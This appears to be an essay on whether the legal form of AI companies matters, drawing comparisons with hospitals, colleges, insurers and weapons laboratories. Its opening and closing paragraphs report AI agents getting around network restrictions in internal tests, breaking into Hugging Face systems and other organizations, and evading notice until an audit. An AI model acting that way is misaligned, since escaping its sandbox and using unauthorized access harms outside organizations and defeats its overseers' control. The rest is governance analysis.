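Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal tests and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Görgen, OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed the websites of two US government agencies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

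These incidents happened despite the companies' duty to the public, but they do not show that mission-bound companies are more dangerous. Anthropic found its cases because it looked for them, and a company that never searches its records will have none to report. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes break-ins by agents of these two companies, but nobody has published a comparable search covering ordinary companies.

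### Carrying over the evidence from older industries

Studies of hospitals, colleges and banks can help fill the gap only to the extent that the conditions that made legal form matter there also apply to AI companies.

| Condition | Situation of AI companies | How much form should matter | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check quality | Customers can judge usefulness but not safety | More, but only for safety | Drug trials run by the manufacturer |
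| Who pays | Most paying customers spend their own money and can switch | Less | Health insurers |
| Competition | A few rivals, each afraid of falling behind | Less | Nonprofit hospitals with for-profit neighbors |
| Capital needs | Huge spending before any reliable profit | Less | Hospitals that converted to raise money |
| Outside enforcement | Few rules with real penalties | More, until the rules tighten | For-profit colleges that received aid with few conditions |
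| Third-party harm | Possible disasters that mostly hurt outsiders | More in theory, with little evidence | Nuclear weapons laboratories |

Programmers can quickly tell whether AI-written code works, so the theory of contract failure predicts that legal form makes little difference to everyday usefulness. But customers cannot check whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The companies design, run and report most of the safety tests themselves, much as drug makers do with trials of their own products. Mission-bound companies also sell the models they test, so their legal form does not remove the conflict of interest. Sponsors' influence on drug research shrank after journals required companies to register trials in advance, and a similar rule for AI tests might do more than a change of legal form.

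AI companies have a stronger financial incentive to serve their customers than for-profit colleges had, because a business will stop paying for a useless AI model, while colleges could collect federal aid for students who learned little. Health insurers are the closest match, because employers also compare prices and can change supplier. When nonprofit insurers became for-profit, premiums rose mainly where the insurer had a large share of the market, so legal form could begin to affect AI prices if one company dominated the market. A large customer can also push a company away from its mission, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

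Competition weakens the effect of legal form, even when directors care about the public. Nonprofit hospitals near for-profits offered fewer money-losing services, and AI companies have made their pledges to pause depend on what competitors do. An AI company may face more pressure than a hospital, because it may not catch up if it stops for a year, while a hospital can reopen a closed psychiatric unit later.

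Influence in the other direction is also possible, and OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise to outside evaluators may be an example. But for-profit nursing homes seem to have improved because some families preferred nonprofits, and few people choose a chatbot by its maker's legal form. In AI, such influence would have to come through employees, public opinion or regulators.

AI companies probably differ most from the older industries in their need for capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $517 billion on computing over eleven months. Investors who supply such sums expect a return, which adds to the pressure toward amoral drift. OpenAI, like some hospitals, has changed its legal form to raise money.

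Weak enforcement makes the owner's intentions matter more. In education, the gap between legal forms was large where public money came with few conditions and small where schools faced yearly tests. Stelling and colleagues report that California's main AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework. At its 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in that amount in about twelve minutes. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies are also building a shared system for governing themselves.

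Enforcement may soon get tougher. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator with the power to block any company's dangerous models. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to minors, following the pattern of an earlier case against Meta. States can bring that kind of lawsuit against a company of any legal form, whereas two attorneys general were able to shape OpenAI's restructuring because of their claim over charitable assets.

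Legal form could matter most for harm to third parties. Ordinary shareholders have limited liability, while Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors have a duty to consider outsiders whom an accident could hurt. Among the older cases, only the thrifts had a reasonable number of failures that hurt outsiders, and those without shareholders took less risk. But they lent to local home buyers and, unlike AI companies, did not need billions of dollars to keep up with rivals.

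The weapons laboratories are closer to AI companies, because they do secret, highly technical work in which a rare accident could harm many people. Los Alamos had serious safety failures even when a university ran it. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when its engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.
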